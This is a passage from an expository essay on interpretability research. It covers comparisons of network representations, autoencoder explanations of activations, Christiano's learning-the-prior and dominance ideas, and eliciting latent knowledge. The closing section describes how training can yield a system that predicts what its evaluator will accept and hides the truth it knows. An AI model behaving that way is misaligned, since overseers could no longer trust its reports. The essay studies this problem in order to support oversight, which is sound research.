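Two networks that must share information can still organize it very differently. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) show this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture, which is also a complete record of the network's behaviour. Each internal unit also has a value at every pixel, so one can draw a picture of what it computes.

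Kumar and colleagues compare two ways of producing the same picture of a skull. The first was Picbreeder, a website where users chose the pictures they liked from a set of 15 and got a new generation of randomly altered versions. An evolutionary algorithm changed both the connections and the weights of the networks that generated the pictures. Users didn't have to aim for a skull, and they could publish a picture for others to continue from.

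The second was stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error. To make the comparison fairer, Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved network as an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation. They then trained another network with the same layout, starting from random weights, for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull, and its picture looks identical to the evolved network's.

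In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry doesn't appear until the final layer, and the units before it show irregular patches that look little like a skull.

Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time to see how the picture changed. In the evolved skull, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made an eye wink. In an evolved picture of an apple, a single weight swung the stem from side to side. In the trained skull, every weight they varied distorted the picture without changing the skull in a meaningful way.

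They call the trained network's organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because it handles one regularity, such as the symmetry, in several disconnected pieces. It is entangled because changing one feature also disturbs others. They hypothesize that large networks have the same problem and that it harms them in three ways:

- **Generalization:** a network may fail to apply a principle where it has few examples, because it learned the principle separately for each familiar context.
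- **Creativity:** a network that doesn't represent what skulls have in common will struggle to produce a new one.
- **Further learning:** an improvement to one copy of a skill won't reach the others, so the network has to learn it again.

Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but failed all three times with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They infer that it used different procedures for the two sums. But it could have used the same procedure for adding and gone wrong earlier, when reading the list of animals. GPT-4 answered such questions correctly, which they say could mean either that it had unified its arithmetic or that it had learned enough separate cases to hide that it hadn't.

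### How much the skulls show

The trained network might still be orderly in a way that is hard to see unit by unit. Mixing the evolved network's units with a matrix *M*, as in the transformation above, would make its tidy pictures messy too. Kumar and colleagues looked for such hidden order by redrawing the trained network along its principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most. It looked slightly more organized, but still far less organized than the evolved one. They also varied the weights along random directions, which doesn't favour any choice of units, and the evolved skull again changed more meaningfully.

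Another worry was that the evolved networks use an unusual mix of units, including sine waves and bell curves. Networks with only standard units were also disorganized when trained on the same pictures.

Other objections are harder to answer with this experiment. The network was trained on a single skull, so nothing in its data showed that a mouth can open while the eyes stay the same. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network on many skulls to see whether it becomes unified, but leave this to future work. They also acknowledge that a different architecture or a modified training method might help.

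The comparison also favours Picbreeder because its users chose which pictures to keep, and they could only build on a picture if altering it produced something interesting. This selects for networks whose weights control meaningful features. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same evolutionary algorithm produced more bloated networks when it had to reproduce a fixed target without human guidance, which supports this explanation. So the disorder may come more from aiming directly at a target than from gradient descent.

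They also didn't test the proposed consequences directly. They judged by eye whether a change to the picture was meaningful, and didn't measure whether the evolved network learned a second skull faster. The experiment does clearly show that two networks with the same output can respond very differently to the same kind of internal change. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) similarly describes fractured representations as ones that can be equivalent on observed data but produce different results under intervention.

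The natural latents theorem wouldn't have guaranteed that the two networks agree here, because nothing varies in a single fixed picture. Suppose instead that a model had to account for many skulls, each with two eyes of the same size but otherwise unrelated halves. Eye size would then be a natural latent across the halves, and any latent that explained how the halves are related would have to determine it. But the model could still store eye size twice, once for each side, so the theorem doesn't rule out fracture.

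### Signs of convergence

Separately trained networks could in principle have very different internal representations, but in practice these often seem similar. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that this is a general trend. They report that as vision and language models get larger, the models represent the distances between inputs in increasingly similar ways. They suggest that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and name the hypothesis after Plato's theory of ideal forms.

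A vision network and a language network have different units, and often different numbers of them, so researchers can't compare their activations directly. Instead, they give the networks matching inputs, such as photographs and their captions, and compare how each network arranges its inputs, mostly using two scores.

**Neighbour overlap** is the share of an input's *k* nearest neighbours in each network that the two networks have in common, averaged over inputs. Huh and colleagues used the 10 nearest neighbours among 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions from Wikipedia. Two unrelated networks would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01.

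**Centred kernel alignment**, or CKA, compares the networks' complete tables of similarities between inputs. Subtract the averages from each table and call the results *KA* and *KB*. CKA is then the cosine of the angle between them:

CKA = ⟨*KA*, *KB*⟩ / (‖*KA*‖ ‖*KB*‖)

CKA is 1 if the tables are proportional. It doesn't change when a representation is rotated or scaled by the same factor in every direction, but it does change when the representation is stretched in only one direction.

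That last property makes CKA a poor guide to shared information. Let *u*, *v* and *w* be independent quantities with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that each network stores two numbers:

| Network A stores | Network B stores | Same information? | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u*, *v* | *v*, *u* | Yes | 1 |
| 10*u*, *v* | *u*, 10*v* | Yes | 0.02 |
| *u*, 0.1*v* | *u*, 0.1*w* | No | 0.9999 |

In the second row, the two representations differ only in the scale of two numbers, but the score is almost zero. The score in the third row is almost perfect even though each network has a quantity that the other lacks entirely, because those quantities vary little. If *v* recorded a rare enzyme deficiency, a network could lack it and the CKA score would barely fall. The regressions that compare networks with brain scans have a different weakness, because they can ignore stretching as well as rotation.

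### Similarity without anything in common

CKA can also be high for networks that have nothing in common. If two networks' activations are pure noise, each with *d* equally variable coordinates, their CKA measured on *n* inputs will average about *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 for 1,024 coordinates and 0.8 for 4,096. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers this baseline, but networks can still score higher just because they are wider.

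Gröger, Wen and Brbić identify this problem and a second one in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, and so more chances of a high score by luck.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and redid the comparison each time to see how high a score can get by chance. They then rescaled the real scores so that 0 means no better than a high chance score and 1 is still perfect. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, they measured the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models. Rescaling lowered this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured with CKA, but it stayed near 0.85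 with neighbour overlap.

They conclude that more capable networks increasingly agree on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian hypothesis.

A high CKA score between two trained networks isn't enough to show that they learned the same thing. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 for untrained language models, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. The paper attributes much of the similarity to the architecture that the models share. Some of it may also come from the text itself, because a random network can preserve much of the similarity between its inputs.

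### Coarse and fine agreement

Neighbour overlap can make two models look more alike when there are few inputs. Among only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a car may be the other vehicles, and a language model will find the same ones from the captions. With millions of pictures, the vision model can find cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds captions about the same make of car. Both choices are reasonable, but the two sets of neighbours no longer match.

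*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by enlarging the collection from 1,024 pairs to 15 million. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap among the 10 nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable when they compared the nearest 1 percent of the collection instead. They conclude that vision and language models divide the world into the same broad categories but arrange the details differently.

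Overlap was much higher between models trained on the same kind of data. In the larger collections, it stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 for two language models or two vision models.

Koepke and colleagues also used a language model to write longer captions for a standard set of photographs, in case the original captions were too short to convey the details. Longer captions helped, but only up to about 100 to 250 words. The researchers then compared how two networks rank the distances between all pairs of inputs. The agreement between vision and language models was only 51 to 58 percent of that between two vision models.

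They also checked whether the original trend had continued in newer language models. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, similarity to the vision model levelled off as the language models improved. The trend partly continued on the language-prediction tests that Huh and colleagues had used.

Some evidence suggests closer agreement. Koepke and colleagues cite Gupta and others, who found in 2026 that a rotation or reflection could map between separately trained models that handle both pictures and text. Such a map preserves every distance, so one that fits well is evidence of much more than shared neighbours. Koepke and colleagues argue that such results come from restricted settings and don't extend to realistic collections of pictures and text.

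### Why the tests disagree

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes the conflict largely to differences in how strict the tests are. If two networks agree on every distance, they must also agree on the order of the distances, and therefore on which inputs are neighbours. The reverse doesn't hold, because squaring every distance changes the geometry but keeps all the neighbours the same. Huh and colleagues made a claim about distances, but their main evidence concerned neighbours.

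Shi and colleagues also dispute parts of both rebuttals. They attribute the fall in overlap at least partly to the change of scale, because when a collection grows and *k* stays at 10, the neighbours lie closer and the test becomes stricter. Koepke and colleagues largely agree that the test is stricter. But on the same test, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models shared neighbours much more often than mixed pairs did, and that difference still needs an explanation.

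Shi and colleagues argue, against Gröger and colleagues, that correcting for chance can remove a real trend. The chance level of the highest score over all layers depends on how many directions a network's activations use, and that number can vary with model size. In one family of language models, the correction turned an upward trend of 0.68 into a downward one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, the trend in CKA kept its original direction after correction. They conclude that the question of convergence in overall geometry remains open.

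*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) looks for agreement beyond immediate neighbours. It compares minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs using the shortest possible total length of links, so shared links could indicate shared large-scale structure. But a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 percent of the links shared by vision and language models. Most of the apparent large-scale agreement therefore repeats the agreement about neighbours.

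Shi and colleagues also studied simple models in which they could prove what training leads to. In one, two learners trained with different objectives ended up with the same order of distances but different distances. So training can make some features of a representation predictable but not others. Their tests on these models mostly confirmed the predictions, but tests on ordinary networks contradicted several.

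### What a similarity score leaves out

A similarity score also depends on the inputs. As *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out, a network's activations reflect both the network and its input data, so the network alone is unlikely to explain the whole score. Two networks might arrange photographs of animals similarly but X-rays differently.

A score also doesn't show how a network computes or uses the information it contains. The final layers of the two skull networks match almost perfectly because they contain the finished picture. A study that reported only the highest score over all layers would rate the networks as nearly identical and miss all the differences found by changing their weights.

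Model stitching comes closer to testing whether one network can use another's information. Researchers attach the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, usually with a small trained adapter between them, and check whether the combination still works. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes stitching as a rigorous test of whether two representations are interchangeable. It uses such measures to study whether learning to predict how an environment responds to actions consistently pushes networks towards similar structures. A successful stitch shows that the second network can work with the first one's information, but a powerful adapter could be doing much of the translation.

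Two networks can have closely matching representations and both be wrong about the world. If both are trained on photographs of huskies in snow, they may learn to group the dogs by the white background. Their representations would then be very similar, but would capture the background instead of the dogs. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues more generally that similar internal structure isn't enough to establish what the structure represents, and suggests looking at how a network uses the structure in a task. A researcher could edit the snow out of the photographs and see whether both networks still recognize the dogs.

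## Judging a human-readable explanation by how well it predicts

Similarity scores compare the activations of two networks, which people can't read, so researchers need another way to judge human-readable explanations. A common test is to use the explanation in place of whatever it explains and measure how much worse the predictions become. Even if they barely change, the explanation may not contain the information in the network.

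### Replacing activations with a readable version

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder gives each direction a strength, which is zero for nearly all of them. Its decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results to reconstruct the activations. Training minimizes the reconstruction error, while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps the number of active directions small. Researchers then read the texts that activate a direction most and label it, for example as "legal language".

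To test the dictionary, they run the language model three times on the same text, as *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes. One run leaves the model unchanged, one sets the layer's activations to zero (ablation), and one puts the reconstructions in their place. The score is

loss recovered = (ablated loss − reconstructed loss) / (ablated loss − original loss)

This is the completeness formula again, with the ablated model as the naive baseline and the original model as the best achievable predictor. Suppose the original loss is 2.0, ablation raises it to 10, and the reconstructions give 2.2. The share of loss recovered is then 7.8/8, or 97.5 percent.

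According to *Beyond Redundancy* (2025), a high score shows that the autoencoder has captured the features most important to the model's predictions. But the baseline is very weak. Guessing uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8, so a model with an ablated loss of 10 predicts barely better than random guessing. If ablation had raised the loss only to 4, the same reconstructions would have scored 90 percent.

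*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting the increase in loss itself for nine models. The table shows the increases for six of them in nats, the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural. The last column gives the increase when the researchers restored the single direction in which the activations vary most, instead of using the autoencoder's reconstruction of it.

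| Model | Original loss | Increase with reconstructions | Increase with one direction restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.958 | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 3.190 | 0.108 | 0.097 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 0.078 |

The two Pythia models show roughly how much an increase like this matters. With reconstructed activations, the larger model's loss rises to 3.205, slightly worse than the smaller model's 3.190. Both models trained on the same amount of text, so the smaller one needed roughly a fifth of the computing power. Swapping in the readable version therefore erased everything the larger model had gained from the extra computing power. If ablation raised the larger model's loss to 10, the same result would appear as about 97 percent of loss recovered.

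Missing information may not explain the whole increase. Later layers never received reconstructed activations during training, so they may handle small errors badly. In Qwen, restoring one direction removed 44 percent of the increase, which suggests that much of it came from reconstructing that direction badly rather than from thousands of missing concepts.

A good score also doesn't show that the dictionary's directions are the ones the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose encoder or decoder stayed frozen at random values. The frozen versions scored only modestly worse on measures of this kind. A version whose decoder could move slightly from its random starting point matched the fully trained autoencoders and sometimes beat them.

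The labels must be tested separately, because training doesn't require the directions to mean anything to a person. Researchers usually score a label by how well it predicts where the direction will be active in new text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, note that the OpenAI researchers who automated this test for neurons warned of its main weakness, which is that it can't distinguish a label that describes what a unit responds to from one that describes something correlated with it. For example, if a direction responds to numbered clauses, the label "legal language" may predict its activity well until someone tests it on a software manual that also has numbered clauses.

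### Explanations in sentences

A newer method from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains activations in ordinary English, without the dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two modified copies of the language model, trained together. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a short description. The reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from the description alone. The closer the reconstruction is to the original activation, the more reward the verbalizer receives.

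Write *h* for an activation, *ĥ* for its reconstruction and *h̄* for the average activation. The score is the share of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Šekrst and Geld give scores of about 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models, each at one layer about two thirds of the way through the network. They argue that such a score shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, the way a passport number identifies a traveller without describing her.

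A false description can still identify an activation. Suppose the verbalizer always wrote "Rome" for texts about Paris and "Paris" for texts about Rome. The reconstructor could learn the swap, and the score would be as high as before. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make this less likely by first training the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude and then penalizing it for drifting from that style. These measures keep the descriptions fluent but don't check whether they are true.

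For each of 40 conversations, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared the reconstruction score of the true account of an activation with the scores of eight accounts of other activations. The true account scored higher in all 320 comparisons. But the paper conjectures that this score can't reliably separate a true account from a fluent copy with one false claim, because it rewards whatever distinguishes activations from one another.

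Reconstructing a single activation under squared error rewards a description only for the average activation it implies, as with the house that was equally likely to sell for 200,000 or 400,000. Two descriptions that fit very different ranges of activations can therefore get the same reward. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a reward based on modeling the whole range of activations that fit a description. In three families of models, this kept the benefits of the usual training and slowed the growth of invented claims.

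Editing a description and watching the model's behaviour gives better evidence than reconstruction alone. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude was about to write the second line of a couplet, and the description mentioned a plan to end it with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The line then ended with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits connect a state to the model's behaviour, but say the edits don't show what kind of state it is. In another experiment, changing "even numbers are rewarded" to "penalized" also changed the output, which would happen whether the state was a belief or only a record of the task's instructions.

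### Searching for notes that help a person predict

These methods start with a trained network and try to explain it. Paul Christiano instead proposed searching directly for notes that would make a person a good predictor, an idea he called learning the prior. Beth Barnes explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*.

Her example uses the dog photographs in which every husky stands on snow. People have labelled these and want to label a second collection, where some huskies stand on grass and a network that looks for white pixels would fail. Barnes's method works like this:

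1. Ask people how plausible various sets of notes are, and how likely each label would be if the notes were true.
2. Train models to imitate both kinds of judgement, since the search needs more of them than people can supply.
3. Search for the notes, *Z*, with the highest score.
4. Give the best notes to people and have them label a sample of the second collection.
5. Train a model to imitate those labels, and use it for the rest of the collection.

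The score adds the plausibility of the notes to the accuracy of a person who uses them:

score(*Z*) = log P(*Z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *Z*)

Here *x* is a photograph and *y* is its label. The sum runs over the first collection, and both probabilities are human judgements. If the people reason consistently, the best *Z* is the set of notes they would find most probable after seeing all the data. The final model only has to imitate people on photographs like those in its training sample, so people decide how to extend the lessons from snow to grass.

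Suppose people find the rule "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" about a thousand times more plausible than the rule "a photograph with white pixels at the bottom shows a husky". That gives the first rule a lead of about 10 bits, so it scores higher if both rules fit the labels equally well.

But this lead is fixed, while any difference in fit grows with the data. If some of the dogs are blurred and the white-pixel rule fits better by 0.02 bits per photograph, it will overtake the other rule after 500 photographs. Better notes could prevent this, if the search found them. With notes that huskies look like wolves and that the ones in the first collection all stand on snow, for example, a reader could use the snow to label the blurred photographs and would know not to rely on it in the second collection.

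### The hope behind the search

Barnes says that people who oversee AI systems need access to all of those systems' knowledge, and that *Z* should be able to capture everything a network could learn. She calls the method more of a research proposal than an algorithm. She doesn't claim that a *Z* that lets people match a network's loss must contain the network's knowledge.

One can reconstruct an argument for that stronger claim. If the network had useful knowledge that *Z* lacked, adding it to *Z* would improve the reader's predictions, so the best possible *Z* must already include it. This resembles the argument that nothing computed from the same input can improve on an optimal predictor, and it has the same weakness. It applies only to the best possible *Z*, but a researcher would know only that the *Z* she had found did about as well as the network.

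Even the best *Z* would leave out some facts, because adding a statement improves the score only if it improves predictions by more than it reduces the notes' plausibility. The rare enzyme deficiency, for example, improves predictions by only 0.0002 bits per patient. If including it makes the notes 10 bits less plausible, the search should add it only once the data cover more than 50,000 patients, about five of whom will have the deficiency. That is a sensible amount of evidence to require, but a network might have learned the fact from fewer cases or from other data, and the notes would then lack information the network has.

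The reader may also predict well by using knowledge that isn't in the notes. In the house-price example, suppose the network uses only the street effect, which gives it an error of 2. A human reader has seen the rooms, and her notes describe most of the street effect but omit a part with a variance of 0.5. Adding the noise of 1 gives her an error of 1.5, so she beats the network even though she and her notes lack some of its information. An encompassing test could reveal this, because adding the network's forecast to hers would improve her prediction.

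The search could also find notes that a person can follow but not understand. Barnes describes a blind person who has to label photographs using only text. She would have to work through each picture pixel by pixel, using calculations in the notes to find edges and shapes. If she made no mistakes, she could predict as well as a network without learning anything about huskies that she could use elsewhere. One reply is that information people can't use adds nothing to the score, because the notes exist only to help people predict. This rules out a secret message, but not a procedure that people can follow without understanding it.

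Barnes suggests letting *Z* be a neural network with written annotations, such as "this neuron detects dog ears". The blind person could then rely on the parts that detect ears, tails and fluffy coats without doing the calculations herself. But the annotations could be wrong. If a part labelled "husky" actually detected snow, she would do just as well on the first collection.

Her answer relies on the human prior. When people judge how plausible *Z* is, they also judge whether the annotations make sense together. Someone who saw that the "snow detector" could trigger the "husky detector" without any help from ears, tail or fur would reject the annotations as implausible. This works if the error shows up in the connections between labelled parts. If the snow detector were labelled "fur", the connections would look fine, and the reader would have to examine the detector itself more closely.

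A more basic problem with using *Z* to find out what a particular network has learned is that the search fits the data and need not examine the network at all. In the husky example, the method succeeds because people choose a different hypothesis from the network's. An overseer could then learn a good deal about dogs from the notes, but nothing about the white-pixel rule that the network would apply to her photographs.

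In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) name both halves of this distinction. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's. They think networks contain explanations that researchers can extract, but they only conjecture that people can always understand the algorithms of networks that generalize. Even a perfect *Z* of the kind Barnes describes would have to be behaviourally faithful only on the data, and would not have to be explanatorily faithful.

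According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Christiano first imagined that the notes, *Z*, would be much larger than a network and that another model would summarize them for people. About a year later, he wrote that *Z* would have to reflect something more like the original network's structure. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, thought the method would probably end up using the network's weights as *Z*. In that case, the method would look a lot like ordinary interpretability research, except that people would also have to judge how plausible the result is.

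### Judging the plausibility of very long notes

People can judge a page of notes, but a *Z* that captured what a large network has learned might fill a library. Barnes hopes that AI systems could help people use such a long *Z*. For example, two systems could debate what the notes imply about a photograph, quoting only the relevant passages to a human judge. This seems reasonable for making predictions, since each photograph requires only a few facts.

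*Notes on Learning the Prior* explains why the plausibility of *Z* as a whole is harder to judge. The obvious measure is the probability that every statement in *Z* is true. If *Z* contains 1,000 independent statements that are each 99 percent likely to be true, that probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If even one statement is certainly false, the probability is zero. In reality the statements depend on each other, and nobody can keep all the dependencies in mind.

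Perhaps people could judge a few statements at a time and combine the results. The post shows why this can fail, using a roll of a four-sided die:

| Statements about the roll | Each statement | Each pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "1 or 4" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "2 or 3" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

A judge who looked only at single statements and pairs would find the two sets equally plausible, even though the second set contradicts itself. The same can happen with larger groups, so judging ten statements at a time wouldn't solve the problem in general. Irving and Rohin Shah suggest studying when such failures occur, so that either a debater can't exploit them or the other debater can always point them out briefly.

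So the proposal depends mostly on the prior, which nobody knows how to compute for a large *Z*. In an interview quoted in *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Barnes called the whole approach the right sort of direction but said that nothing they had in mind seemed likely to work yet.

### A stricter standard than loss

Christiano's definition of "better informed" in *Towards formalizing universality*, which relies on an observer who learns about both sets of beliefs, doesn't involve a score. To make it exact, treat a set of beliefs as a table with an expected value for every quantity. Let 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² be two such tables, and let 𝔼 be the beliefs of the observer, or judge. Then 𝔼¹ epistemically dominates 𝔼², from the judge's point of view, if

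𝔼[*X* | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[*X*] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity *X* and every suitable fact Φ about the two tables. (A suitable fact is roughly one that the judge could confirm by checking a limited number of entries.) The left side is the value the judge expects *X* to have after learning the fact. The right side is the value she then expects 𝔼¹ to give it. If the two are always equal, nothing she could learn about 𝔼² would make her depart from 𝔼¹.

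The agent who knows only the street fails this test against the agent who knows only the rooms, even though her loss is lower. Suppose the judge hears that the first agent expects a house to sell for 20,000 above the local average and that the second expects 10,000 above it. Knowing what each has seen, the judge adds the two amounts and expects 30,000. The right side of the equation is still 20,000, so the first agent doesn't dominate the second.

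The condition is much stronger than predictive containment for a single outcome because it covers every quantity. An agent who doesn't know the dog's name can't dominate one who does, even if dogs' names have no bearing on price, because "1 if the dog is called Rex, 0 if not" is also a bounded quantity. Dominance is therefore closer to full containment, but it relies on the judge's trust instead of a calculation from one state to the other.

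Most programs don't contain a table of beliefs, so Christiano considers many ways of ascribing beliefs to them. For example, one could ask a chess program questions, or assume it's trying to win and work out what it must believe about the position. A question-answering system is ascription universal if it can dominate the beliefs that any reasonable method would ascribe to any program. No fixed system could do this, since there is always a more sophisticated program, so Christiano lets the system use more resources for more complex programs. In practical versions, the system could also inspect the program or, for a neural network, the training process.

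In one of his examples, a program forecasts whether the stock market will rise today by filling in a large table of numbers, which represent many related propositions and must satisfy certain consistency rules. It outputs only one entry. Its track record is evidence about that entry but doesn't directly test the others, which may also contain accurate information about the economy. To dominate this program, a system would have to work out what the other entries represent and how far to trust them, as well as match its forecasts.

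Christiano hopes that a good reasoner could do this by looking for the simplest explanation of the program's success. If the entries describe real propositions, that one fact would explain both why the rules of consistency hold and why the forecasts are good. He calls this discussion speculative, and the approach depends on the true interpretation being simpler than the alternatives.

A drawback of dominance as a test is that it depends on the judge. A system that Christiano trusts completely might not satisfy someone who knows things he doesn't. Trust can also depend on how a system gets its answer. If one program calculates a result and another has the same result written into its code as a guess, a judge might reasonably trust only the first.

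The equation also requires 𝔼¹ to know everything the judge knows. A commenter on the post gave the example of a random number the judge has just thought of. The judge knows the number and 𝔼¹ doesn't, so the two sides of the equation differ, although this has nothing to do with how 𝔼¹ compares with 𝔼². The commenter suggested asking only whether 𝔼² adds anything once the judge knows 𝔼¹'s estimate of *X*. Christiano replied with a case in which this proposal also fails.

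Suppose two experts both know how much money is in each of two boxes, but only the judge knows which box she will open. Each expert estimates the money in that box as the average of the two amounts. The judge could improve on this estimate by learning how much either expert believes is in the box she will open. The revised condition therefore fails too, even though the experts know exactly the same things. Christiano would like a definition without this problem and presents his own as preliminary.

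### Asking the network what it knows

People could train a network to report its beliefs instead of reconstructing those beliefs themselves. Christiano and colleagues introduced this problem, called eliciting latent knowledge, with the example of a diamond in a vault watched by a camera. If a system answers "yes" when someone asks whether the diamond is still there, it might be reporting its own information about the diamond, or it might be predicting what a person watching the camera feed would conclude. The two answers agree as long as the camera shows what is in the vault. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, only a system that reports its own information gives the right answer.

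*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem formally. It uses a diagram in which arrows between variables represent causes, with special nodes for the system's answers and its reward. An answer is truthful if it gives the variable's real value, and honest if it gives the value the system considers most probable. An evaluator rewards each answer that matches its own best guess.

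Their main theorem makes several assumptions:

- The system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and each question refers unambiguously to one of them.
- The system makes no mistakes about what it directly observes.
- The evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other conditions.
- Training is indifferent between all systems that choose the best answers, as measured by the reward, in every training condition.

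Under these assumptions, training may produce a system that simulates the evaluator instead of one that answers honestly. For example, suppose a system learns to say whether code is correct, and a human engineer labels all the training examples correctly. Answering honestly and predicting the engineer's label then receive exactly the same reward. The answers differ only on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the training data includes no such code.

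The result is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict. Suppose the engineer misses a kind of bug that occurs in 5 percent of the training examples. A system that knows about these bugs and answers honestly gets the reward 95 percent of the time, while one that predicts the engineer's labels gets it every time. Friedl and colleagues prove that in this situation every system that gets the highest possible reward in all conditions simulates the evaluator.

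The word "impossibility" makes the main theorem sound stronger than it is. The proof shows only that if an honest and a dishonest system earn the same reward, and training doesn't favor either, training might produce either one. It doesn't establish how likely the dishonest one is. Real training favors some equally accurate networks over others, in ways researchers understand poorly. Christiano has argued that producing answers that look right to people may be simpler to learn than giving accurate answers about things people can't check. But a system that predicts what will look right needs a model of the evaluator, which an honest system could do without.

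The theorem also assumes shared variables, which guarantees that every question has an honest answer in the system's own terms. The problem could be harder without this assumption, because a network that divides the world differently from people might have no variable that corresponds to "the diamond". Friedl and colleagues say it's then unclear what an honest answer would be. The conditions for natural latents, under which two models must share a variable, would help if they held for the variables people ask about.

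A training method could avoid the theorem's conclusion by preferring some systems to others that earn the same reward. Imitative generalization tries to do this by judging how plausible the notes are, so it matters a great deal that a large *Z* is hard to judge. Another option is to examine the system's internal state as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback.

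*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether the descriptions these autoencoders produce reveal knowledge that a model hasn't stated, show that a hint misled it, and expose facts it has made up. All of the results improved early in training, but some got worse with longer training. Training a verbalizer longer to help rebuild activations therefore doesn't reliably make its descriptions more useful for checking what the model knows.
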